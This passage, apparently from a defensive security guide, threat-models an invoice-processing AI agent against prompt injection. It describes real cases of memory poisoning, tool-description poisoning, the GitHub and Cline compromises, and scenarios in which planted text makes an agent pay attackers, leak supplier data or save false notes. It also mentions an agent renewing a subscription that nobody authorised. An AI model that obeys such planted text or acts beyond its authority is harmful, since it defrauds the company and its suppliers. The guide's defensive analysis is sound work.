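The researchers ran every attack on their own accounts and told Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and adding classifiers to detect injections. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working. Google says it validated the new defences through internal testing.

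### Saved memory and other agents

Planted text can outlast the session in which the agent reads it. Gemini stores facts about the user in "Saved Info". Nassi and colleagues describe an injection that takes over one session and writes an item to this store. In later sessions, Gemini treats the item as something the user wanted remembered. It might, for example, recommend the attacker's investment scheme in every conversation. Nassi and colleagues did not repeat this attack because someone had already demonstrated it against Gemini's web application.

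The invoice agent could save a note that a supplier has changed banks and that a clerk has confirmed the new account. In every later run, the agent would read this note as the company's own record. Deleting the original email would not remove the note, and if the framework does not log which message led to which note, nobody could tell that the two were connected. The assessor should ask for that log and for a way to delete every note that came from a given sender.

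Messages from other agents can also carry an attacker's text. The Gemini assistants consist of several agents under an orchestrator, a central model that plans the work and assigns it to them. As a precaution, Google allowed only the orchestrator to start other agents and kept each agent's working text separate. But the orchestrator had to read each agent's answer, and the calendar agent's answer included the invitation's title, which contained the planted text. That text led the orchestrator to start the agent that controls home appliances, even though that agent had never read the invitation.

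The rule for derived text gives an agent's message the lowest label of anything that agent has read. Suppose the company later connects the invoice agent to a second agent that summarises supplier contracts. The summaries are untrusted because suppliers help to write the contracts, even though both agents are internal software on internal servers.

### Tool descriptions

The model reads the descriptions of all the agent's tools, even those the agent never uses. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that plant instructions in these descriptions.

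A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such an attack. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server that they controlled, which offered one trivial tool. The agent never called this tool, but the tool's description made it send its next WhatsApp message to the attacker's number, with the user's chat history attached. Isolating the second server from other software would not have helped, because the attack needs only the description.

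The program did ask the user to approve the message. But the approval box showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the stolen text was outside the visible part of the box. The assessor should therefore check exactly what an approver sees before relying on a person to catch planted text.

Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message for the agent to read. This leaked the user's contacts but was somewhat harder to do. The researchers suspect that models give less weight to a tool's output than to the instructions in its description. This is a guess from a single set-up, but if it is right, even short tool descriptions need close reading.

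Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) independently demonstrated a description that sends the whole conversation to an attacker. Such a description can stay inactive until a certain phrase or kind of data appears, so an uneventful trial run does not prove that a description is safe.

Invariant Labs advises caution about connecting servers you do not trust, but offers no fix. At registration, the assessor can at least read every description in the trial run's input. The invoice agent has seven, all short. The company knows who wrote six of them: the makers of the agent framework, the mail and payment providers, and its own developers. The seventh comes from the open-source attachment server and is untrusted until someone at the company has read it and pinned the version. A server can also change its description after approval.

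### Public issues and the Cline release

Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, can report a fault in a public repository by filing an "issue". Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a developer with one public and one private repository who asks an agent to look through the public one's open issues. An attacker's issue makes the agent read the private repository and copy what it finds into a proposed change on the public one, where anybody can read it. In a test on repositories set up for the purpose, an agent running Claude 4 Opus published the names of the owner's private projects, their salary and their plan to move to South America.

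Every tool in this case was genuine and worked as intended. The GitHub server returned the issue as the attacker had written it, so GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing the server. A trust label should therefore apply to the content a tool returns, regardless of whether the company trusts the tool. Invariant Labs recommends narrower permissions, such as one repository per session, and sells software that enforces such rules.

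The cases described so far are all demonstrations by researchers. The best-documented case of 2026 had real victims, and it too probably began with a public issue. It involved Cline, an open-source coding assistant whose maintainers added an AI agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* disclosed that until 9 February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account could have used this agent to take over Cline's releases. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands and write files. It also shared stored build files with the process that publishes new versions, and that process held the publishing credentials.

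On 17 February somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the program also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the machine. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package more than once. Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that its editor extensions were unaffected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the maintainers issued a new version, revoked the compromised token and changed how they authenticate releases.

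Accounts differ on how the attacker got the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used the issue agent to steal the credentials. The second account fits the dates better, because Khan says the flaw was open only until 9 February. But SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, so prompt injection is the probable cause of the Cline compromise, not a confirmed one.

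### Skills and configuration files

A skill contains instructions for the model to follow, so an attacker who can edit one does not need to disguise the planted text. The publisher can edit it, and so can anyone who can change the publisher's files or who steals the publisher's credentials. If the skill updates itself, their changes reach the agent without any action by the company. The Cline release was a program, not a skill, but it gives an idea of how far an altered package can spread in eight hours.

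Configuration files are a less direct route. Anyone who can change a project's configuration file can add an MCP server, whose tool description then goes into the model's input. A developer who opens a stranger's downloaded project with an agent may bring in the stranger's configuration too. The assessor should check whether the program prompts the user before it uses such a file, and who can approve changes to the project.

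The invoice agent needs no skills, and its configuration can be a single file that only two named administrators may edit. The file is then labelled controlled. If the whole finance department can write to its folder, the label drops to internal.

### Measurements on the public web

Researchers can search the public web for planted instructions because anyone can download large parts of it. In April 2026, Google published the results of such a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each hold 2–3 billion pages. The archive contains mostly static pages, including blogs and forums, and leaves out most social media. Google first looked for pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, but most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. Its Gemini model therefore classified the intent of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the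 results.

Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Website owners played pranks on AI assistants, asked them to add context to summaries, promoted their own businesses or tried to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, and these looked like experiments by individuals. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods from published research.

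Google also repeated the search on several snapshots and found that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed an attacker who avoided them.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written 81% of the injections. Contributors, such as people who post job advertisements, had written 18%, and commenters about 2%.

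Adding data from two internet-scanning services raised the total to 15,387 injections. More than half tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and only 13 tried to extract secrets or system prompts. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, so a clerk who opened the page would not see them.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. These figures are for crude, much-copied injections already on the web, and an attacker who wrote one for a particular agent could succeed much more often.

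Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring data. It describes twelve live cases and considers the attack "actively weaponized". Four cases are relevant to a finance department because the pages were written to make an agent pay for a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. Another page advertised a scam product and contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer of this kind. In its data, 28.6% of the attempts were meant only to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. Unit 42's text and charts disagree on some of the smaller shares.

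Unit 42 and Google disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found people planting instructions on real websites, mostly with little skill, and neither reports a confirmed victim. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one page in 124,000.

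These studies cover only one of the invoice agent's five entry points and give no comparable counts for mailboxes, supplier forms or saved notes. They also measure text aimed at any AI system that happens to read it, whereas someone who emails the accounts address has chosen the company. The finance department can get some evidence of its own by counting the fraudulent invoices it already receives. The people who send them have the address and a motive, and would only need to add text aimed at the agent.

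## Tracing and ranking the paths from planted text to harm

All five of the invoice agent's entry points are untrusted, but text that reaches the model does no harm until the agent acts on it. To answer Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?", the assessor pairs every entry point with every consequential action. For each pair, called an injection path, the assessor works out what would happen if text from that entry point led to that action.

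### The matrix

The invoice agent has five consequential actions: updating a supplier record, sending email, queuing a payment, fetching a web address and writing a saved note. Fetching a web address counts because the address can carry data out of the company. Writing a saved note needs no tool call, but it counts because it changes what every later run reads. The attachment tool stays off the list only if somebody confirms that it processes files locally, as described. If it uploads them, it adds a sixth action and five more paths.

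Five entry points and five actions give 25 paths. Each cell below gives one example of the harm.

| Entry point | Fetch a web address | Update a supplier record | Send email | Queue a payment | Write a saved note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Bank details leave in the address | A supplier's account number changes | A competitor receives contract prices | The sender receives up to £2,000 at a time | Later runs accept new bank details as confirmed |
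| Attachments | The text of old invoices leaves | A supplier's contact address changes to the attacker's | Suppliers receive fraudulent mail from a genuine address | The company pays an invoice twice | Later runs skip the duplicate check for one sender |
| Web pages | The agent opens a second page, with data in its address | Details from a false supplier website enter the record | A clerk receives a summary with a harmful link | The company pays for something nobody ordered | Later runs treat the false website as genuine |
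| Supplier-record fields | Other suppliers' details leave | The planted text spreads to other records | One supplier learns another's bank details | A supplier receives more than it is owed | Later runs favour one supplier |
| Saved notes | Data leaves in every run | An account number changes weeks after the attacker's email | An outsider receives a copy of every reply | Small payments recur in every run | A false note returns after staff delete it |

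Text planted in any of the sources could lead to most of the harms, because the model reads everything as one input. The assessor should therefore cross out a path only if a program blocks it. For example, a framework could withhold the payment tool from any run that has opened a web page. The invoice agent's framework has no such block, so all 25 paths are open. Unit 42 found live web pages written to make agents pay, so even the path from a web page to a payment is plausible.

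In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, the advice is to follow each path from the untrusted text to the action and then find the independent boundary that limits the effect. For each path, the assessor can write down

- who can write the text, and how it reaches the model;
- which tool calls follow, and whose credentials they use;
- which limits a program enforces along the way;
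- the worst result the agent can complete before a separate decision is necessary, which OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect";
- who would notice, and when.

### Three paths in full

The path from a message to a payment is the shortest. One evening, a stranger emails the accounts address an invoice for £1,900 that contains planted text. The agent reads the message that night, and the model calls the payment tool with the stranger's account number. The payment system releases the money because the amount is below £2,000. There is no limit on the daily total, so the agent could make 20 such payments, worth £38,000, before anyone arrives in the morning. Staff might not notice until a clerk reconciles the accounts.

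The £2,000 limit caps each payment, but it does not ensure that the company owes the money. OpenAI gives a similar example with no attacker. An invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

The path from a supplier field to a web address starts on the online form, where the attacker registers as a supplier and plants text among the delivery instructions. The attacker then sends an ordinary invoice, which a filter on incoming mail would not stop because the planted text is not in it. To match the invoice, the agent looks up the supplier in the database, which brings the delivery instructions into the model's input. The model then queries other suppliers' records and requests a web page whose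 address contains their account numbers. No program limits which addresses the agent may request, so the request goes through and whoever runs that web server can read the numbers. No company record changes, so only the network log would show the leak. The company could not undo it and would have to warn every affected supplier.

The third path has two stages. First, a message leads the agent to save a note saying that a supplier has moved to a new bank account and that a clerk has confirmed the change. No money moves that night. Three weeks later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice for £80,000. The agent reads the invoice together with the note and changes the account number in the supplier's record. The payment is over £2,000, so a clerk has to approve it. The clerk sees a genuine invoice, the right amount and an account number that matches the company's record, and approves the payment.

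Although the approval step works as designed, it fails on this path because the clerk checks the payment against a record that the agent has altered. The approval would count as an independent boundary only if the clerk checked the account against a source that the agent cannot change.

### Attacks in several stages

The path through saved notes resembles that of conventional malware, which often enters a system, stays there and does its damage later. Security specialists call such a sequence of steps a kill chain. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose one for prompt injection. They use "promptware" to mean planted text that behaves like malware.

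| Stage | What happens | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text reaches the model's input | Through any of the five entry points |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse | Often unnecessary, since paying invoices is the agent's job |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model looks for useful tools and data | The attacker need not know the seven tools in advance |
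| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | In saved notes or supplier records |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Possible, because the agent has saved notes and a web tool |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | By email to a supplier whose own agent reads it |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | A payment, a changed record or stolen data |

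Attackers may skip or merge stages, and Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification. For a registration assessment, it is most useful for finding paths that a single-run matrix would miss. In the command-and-control row, for example, neither the notes nor the web tool looks especially dangerous alone, but together they could let an attacker change the agent's instructions every night without sending another email.

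The researchers distinguish two kinds of persistence, and the invoice agent is vulnerable to both. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the planted text stays in a document, email or database until the application retrieves it. For example, the agent reads text planted in a supplier's delivery instructions only when it looks up that supplier. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in a memory that the application loads every time, such as the invoice agent's saved notes.

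Brodt and colleagues also sorted 36 incidents and studies, dated from February 2023 to January 2026, by the stages each one reached. None of the three from 2023 reached at least four stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 later ones, although the paper's text gives lower totals in places. No attack reached more than five. Persistence appeared in 12 of the 21 most recent cases, but only two of the 36 had command and control through prompts alone.

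Most of these cases are demonstrations, and the researchers chose the prominent ones. The counts show that longer attacks are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals use them. A researcher who wants a new result also has a reason to add a stage to an attack.

The number of stages in a path also doesn't show how much harm it can do. In November 2024, someone won a public contest by persuading Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over the $47,000 prize. The attack needed only three stages: a direct message, a way around the agent's instructions and a transfer. The invoice agent's payment path is about as short.

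The assessor can find longer paths by checking which actions put text where the agent will later read it. Writing a note obviously does. Updating a supplier record can fill a free-text field, fetching an address brings back a page, and an email may bring a reply. For saved notes alone, four other entry points can lead to a note and the note can lead to four other actions, which gives 16 two-stage paths. Listing them all would add little. It is enough to give the writing of a note the consequence of the worst action that a later run could take. If c(a) is the consequence of an action a, then

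c(write a note) = max c(a),

taken over every other action the agent can perform.

### The lethal trifecta

A security team with dozens of agents to register also needs a quick way to spot the dangerous ones. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, involved all three.

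The invoice agent has all three. It can read suppliers' bank details, processes strangers' mail, and can send email and request web pages. It needs the bank details and the mail for its work, so the company would have to cut off outside communication. Removing the web tool would not be enough, because data could still leave by email, in payment references or through images that a clerk's mail program loads.

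Suppose the company closes all of these routes. The agent now sends plain-text email to clerks only, every payment carries a fixed reference, and the web tool is gone. It no longer has the trifecta, but a stranger's message can still make it queue £1,900 for the stranger's account. This fraud leaks no data, so a test for data theft does not detect it. Willison (2025) writes in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft and leaves out other, even nastier risks from agents with tools.

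### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover actions such as payments. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

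"Changing state" means altering something outside the model, such as a record or an account balance. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act on its own. Meta requires at least human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

The invoice agent has all three, even after the company has closed every route for leaks, because queuing a payment changes state. Under the rule, it may not run unsupervised. The existing approval step does not meet this requirement because it covers only payments over £2,000.

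Meta explains how an email assistant could drop each property, and the invoice agent has the same options. It could give up A by reading mail only from trusted senders, but then it could not handle new suppliers, and an attacker might break into a trusted supplier's mailbox. Without B, it would lose access to the supplier database and the payments account, and could do little except sort invoices. Giving up C is the most practical choice. The agent would prepare record changes and payments at night, and a clerk would check and release them in the morning. Meta admits that the rule is difficult to apply to background processes, for which human approval may be disruptive or ineffective.

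Willison welcomed the Rule of Two as the best practical advice available while defences remain unreliable, but he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and changes state can do harm even without private data. One of the rule's creators replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can change things only where changes matter little, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and the creator described the rule as a minimum bar, not sufficient security.

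The reply works for the invoice agent, because a payments account is plainly a sensitive system. But it makes the result depend on what the company considers sensitive. If a department dismissed the payment queue as unimportant because of the £2,000 limit, it would conclude that an agent with access only to that queue lacked B, and the agent would pass.

Saved notes cause another difficulty, because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose the company splits the work between an evening session that reads strangers' mail and writes notes, and a night session that reads only the notes and updates supplier records. An attacker's message can change an account number through the notes, even though the night session appears to have B and C but not A, and so seems to comply. Under the labelling rule for derived text, the notes are untrusted, so the night session also has A.

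An agent that satisfies the rule may still mislead people. If the invoice agent only drafts payments, a planted message can lead it to describe a false invoice as routine, and a hurried clerk may approve it. The limitations Meta lists for the rule include misinformation in an agent's answers and users who confirm without looking.

Neither test ranks anything. The invoice agent would fail both in the same way if its payment limit were £2 million.

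### Scores for likelihood and impact

Security teams often rank threats by combining estimates of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. DREAD, a method from Microsoft, adds five ratings from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 50: damage, reproducibility (how easily an attack can be repeated), exploitability (how little skill or equipment it takes), affected users and discoverability. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used DREAD to score 57 threats to systems that connect models to tools through MCP. They count totals of 40 or more as critical, from 25 to below 40 as high, and from 11 to below 25 as medium.

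| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 |
| Confused deputy | 10 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 42 |
| Excessive agency (too much autonomy) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Overly broad permissions | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 21 |

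A general score for prompt injection cannot help an organisation choose between agents. The invoice agent and an agent that summarises public notices for one employee would both get the maximum of 50, because both are exposed to prompt injection.

The low score for overly broad permissions is more misleading, because an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage an injection can do. A company that worked down this list would start with a model weakness it cannot repair and reach the permissions, which it can change in an afternoon, near the end.

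Huang and colleagues scored kinds of threat across a whole protocol, not the paths in one company's agent, and they acknowledge that their scores are subjective. Using DREAD to score each path separately would help, but two problems would remain. Damage makes up only a fifth of the total, so an attack that did no damage would still score 40, and count as critical, if the other four ratings were 10. The damage scale also fits a finance department badly. It has levels for disclosing information (5) and compromising individuals' non-sensitive data (8), but none for stolen money.

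OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities starts with the standard severity score for software flaws and adjusts it for agent traits such as autonomy and memory. This should help to distinguish a simple agent from a powerful one, but the traits describe the agent as a whole, so they do not show which of its 25 paths to deal with first. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi and colleagues rated their attacks on Gemini by likelihood and impact for an individual user. A company that used those ratings would have to reassess the impact, because changing a supplier's bank account does a different kind of harm from opening the windows of a home.

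Many risk registers use a simpler method, which multiplies a likelihood score from 1 to 5 by an impact score from 1 to 5. The invoice agent's assessor might score six of the paths like this.

| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to supplier record | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Message to email | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Message to payment | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Supplier field to web address | 2 | 3 | 6 |
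| Message to saved note to supplier record | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Web page to payment | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The path from a message to a payment gets a 4 for likelihood because fraudsters already send false invoices, and a 2 for impact because one payment cannot exceed £2,000. The path through saved notes gets a 1 for likelihood because two things have to go wrong.

These likelihoods are guesses. If the assessor gave the path through saved notes a likelihood of 3 instead of 1, its score would rise to 15 and move it from fifth place to joint first. At registration, nobody has seen this agent under attack, so the assessor can't show that 1 is the better estimate. Multiplying the numbers makes the result look more certain than it is. A department that wants its agent approved will also tend to choose the lower number.

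### Ranking by consequence

The alternative is to assume, as David C recommends for the worst case, that the attacker already controls the model, and to rank the paths by what happens next. The assessor ranks them first by how serious their consequences are. If two paths are equally serious, the one whose harm is harder for staff to undo ranks higher, and if they are still tied, the one that is easier for an attacker to reach does. Because ease of access only breaks ties, an easy path to a trivial harm always ranks below a difficult path to a serious one.

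For the invoice agent, the finance director might decide that a financial loss with no fixed limit is worse than disclosing suppliers' details. That decision would change the ranking of the six paths.

| Rank | Path | Worst result before an independent decision | Can staff undo it? | Who can start it | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message to payment | Any number of payments of up to £2,000 in one night | Not after release | Anyone with the address | 3 |
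| 2 | Web page to payment | The same | Not after release | Whoever can write to a page the agent opens | 6 |
| 3 | Attachment to supplier record | Large payments to the wrong account until someone notices | Until the next payment | Anyone with the address | 1 |
| 4 | Message to saved note to supplier record | The same | Until the next payment | Anyone with the address, in two stages | 5 |
| 5 | Message to email | An outsider receives all suppliers' details | No | Anyone with the address | 2 |
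| 6 | Supplier field to web address | The same | No | Anyone who registers as a supplier | 4 |

The payment from a message moves to first place because this method is based on the most the agent could do, whereas the earlier score was based on one typical payment. Without a daily limit, the £2,000 limit per payment does not cap the total loss. If the payment system enforced a daily limit of £5,000, that would cap the loss and move every path that ends in a payment down the ranking.

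Both payment paths are now at the top, even though one of them came last by score. This grouping is useful because a limit in the payment system applies to all five entry points, whatever the model does. A better filter on incoming mail would reduce the risk from only one or two of them and would sometimes fail.

The top of the list shows the agent's blast radius, the most harm it could do with the permissions it holds. OpenAI uses "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after enforced controls, so the assessor should repeat the ranking once the company has chosen its controls. Requiring approval for one action may leave other paths open. In another example from the guide, an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies, and a person must approve each one. This limits what the agent can send, but the agent may already have read a sensitive case, and the data could still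 leave by another route.

Consequence ratings involve judgement too. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) set a severity out of 10 for each tool in their experiments: 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending email, 9 for changing a configuration, and 10 for sending confidential data out. Their results show why severity matters as well as the number of successful attacks. In one simulation of the worst case, where the model always obeys the attacker, 23% of attacks succeeded, but the average harm was only 0.69 out of 10 because the defences had left only minor actions open.

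Aljumaily and colleagues' scale would need changes to suit the invoice agent. They rate each tool regardless of what the agent writes with it, so a false statement in a file gets a 3. If the assessor treated updating a supplier record as a similar kind of write, one of the agent's most expensive paths would rank near the bottom. The ratings have to come from people who know what the company does with the data. The finance director is more likely than a security specialist to know that clerks pay whichever account is in the record.

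### Why likelihood still matters

If a company ranks attacks only by consequence, almost any agent with a powerful tool will have some terrible outcome at the top of its list. A company with 200 agents cannot treat all of them as emergencies, so it also needs some idea of which attacks are more probable.

It helps to separate two things that a likelihood score usually mixes: how easily an attacker can try, and how often an attempt works. The assessor can find out the first at registration by checking who can write to each entry point and what it would cost them. The second depends on the model and on the attacker's skill, and it matters less when attempts are cheap. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

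P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An attacker may do better by learning from each failure, or worse by repeating the same text. But an agent that handles 4,000 messages a month would give an attacker many chances, so it is sensible to assume that an attack by email will eventually work.

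The assumption is less useful when each attempt is difficult. To plant text in the description of the invoice agent's attachment tool, an attacker would have to steal a maintainer's credentials or get the maintainers of the open-source server to accept a change. A failed attempt might put the maintainers on guard, so the attacker may get only one or two chances. In that case, a low success rate does lower the risk.

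Likelihood also differs between products. Huang and colleagues tested four kinds of tool-poisoning attack on seven programs that connect models to MCP tools. By their count, all four worked on Cursor, a coding program, and none worked on Claude Desktop, although both used the same model. Four attacks are too few for a reliable rate, and they write elsewhere in the paper that no program blocked every type of attack. Still, the difference is large enough to matter to a company choosing between products.

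The assessor can use consequence to decide which paths need a control before approval, and likelihood to decide which of several equally serious paths to work on first. For example, if the finance department receives 30 fraudulent invoices a month by email and has never had a suspicious entry on its supplier form, the assessor should start with the mailbox. But a path that could cause severe harm should stay on the list if its low likelihood is only a guess.

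## Choosing controls before approval

To answer Shostack's third question, "What are we going to do about it?", the assessor starts from the invoice agent's 25 open paths and notes beside each control which of them it closes, because some sensible precautions close none. Encrypting the supplier database, for example, protects the data from a thief who copies the disk, but the agent's own queries still return readable data.

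Controls also differ in what has to go wrong before they fail. The table runs from strongest to weakest.

| Control | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Remove an entry point or tool | Someone puts it back |
| Narrow permissions and arguments | A permitted value turns out to be harmful, or the system that enforces the limit has a flaw |
| Separate the part that reads from the part that acts | Planted text changes a value that the acting part uses |
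| Enforce policy outside the model | The policy lacks a rule, or its code misreads a call |
| Require human approval | The approver misses something |
| Filter and detect | The attacker's text gets past the filter |

The order is a rule of thumb, since an attentive clerk may do better than a badly written policy. But no planted text can make the model use a tool that the company has removed, so it makes sense to start at the top.

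### Removing entry points and tools

The invoice agent uses web pages mostly to look up unfamiliar suppliers, and a clerk can do that. Withdrawing the web tool removes one entry point and one action, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 paths. Turning off the saved notes removes one more of each, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9. It also stops attacks that rely on a note surviving into a later run, such as the one that diverted an £80,000 payment. The agent will no longer remember that a certain supplier sends every invoice twice, but a program can catch duplicates by comparing each invoice with past payments.

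A company can also remove tools for one run at a time. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe agents that commit to the tools a task requires. The software then disables the others. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested such a filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 1.5%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking also fell, from 66.3% to 48.3%.

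The filter also did noticeably worse against attacks that use a permitted tool but change the recipient or amount. Those attacks matter most for the invoice agent because it needs the payment tool to do its job.

### Narrowing permissions and arguments

The agent has to query the supplier database, but it doesn't need the free-text fields. If the query tool returns only supplier numbers, order numbers and unpaid balances, text planted through the online form no longer reaches the model. That leaves two entry points (messages and attachments) and three actions, which combine into six paths.

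The agent doesn't need bank details either. The payment tool can accept a supplier number instead of an account number, and the payment system can look up the account. The company should also give the agent its own read-only database login and its own payment key, so that the agent can no longer delete suppliers through the shared account.

An attacker can get around a limit on email recipients if the agent can edit the list of allowed addresses. Suppose the assessor proposes that the mail system refuse any address that is not in the supplier database. An attacker's message could lead the agent to replace a supplier's contact address with the attacker's, which the update tool allows. If the agent then emails other suppliers' invoices to that supplier, the mail system will find the address on file and send them to the attacker.

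The assessor can find this mistake by asking who can write to each list that a control relies on. If the agent or anyone outside the company can write to a list, it is untrusted.

The company could withdraw the update tool. The agent would report requested changes to a clerk, who would make them after phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. This leaves two actions and so four paths. Withdrawing the tool does not fully repair the email limit, however, because a stranger who registers through the online form also gets an address on file. The company therefore needs to limit the content of the emails too. The agent can choose from a few fixed replies, such as "we have received your invoice", and a program can fill in the details from the recipient's own records.

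For payments, the payment system can enforce four rules:

- it pays only the account on the supplier's record, which a clerk has verified;
- it pays no more than the unpaid balance of a purchase order that an employee raised;
- it releases no single payment over £2,000 without a clerk;
- it releases no more than £5,000 a day in total without a clerk.

### Separating reading from acting

The four remaining paths start from messages and attachments, which the agent has to read. Separation lets a model read them without letting their text control what happens next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the aim is to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in.

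The best-known method is the two-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model has the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them. Applied to an invoice, it works like this:

1. A message arrives. The software stores it under the label MESSAGE-1 and tells the privileged model only that a message has come in.
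2. The privileged model asks for the supplier number and the amount in MESSAGE-1.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns two values, which the software stores as SUPPLIER-1 and AMOUNT-1.
4. The privileged model calls the payment tool with these two labels, without having seen the values.
5. The software replaces the labels with the values and makes the call.

If the message contains an instruction to email the supplier list to an outsider, the quarantined model may attempt to follow it but cannot send email. The privileged model never receives the instruction. Planted text can still make the quarantined model return a false amount, so the payment rules remain necessary.

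Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
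| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Two models | The privileged model handles labels, and the quarantined model handles text | Falsify the values behind the labels |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify the data that the program handles |
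| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

The map-reduce example is close to the invoice agent. An agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. In a careless design, a maliciousFile could make the agent read other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most get itself included in the email.

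An assistant that writes free-form replies is harder to protect. In another case from the same paper, a user asks an email assistant to reply with whatever information the sender requested. With a fixed plan, planted text cannot add a new kind of action, but it can still make the assistant search more widely and put what it finds into the reply in invisible characters. The invoice agent avoids this problem because its replies are fixed.

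The invoice agent takes nearly the same steps for every invoice, so it can use a simpler design than two models. The company's developers can write those steps once, as a program. A single model without tools reads each message and returns a supplier number, an order number, an amount and one of three labels: pay, reply or pass to a clerk. The program rejects any output in another format.

### CaMeL

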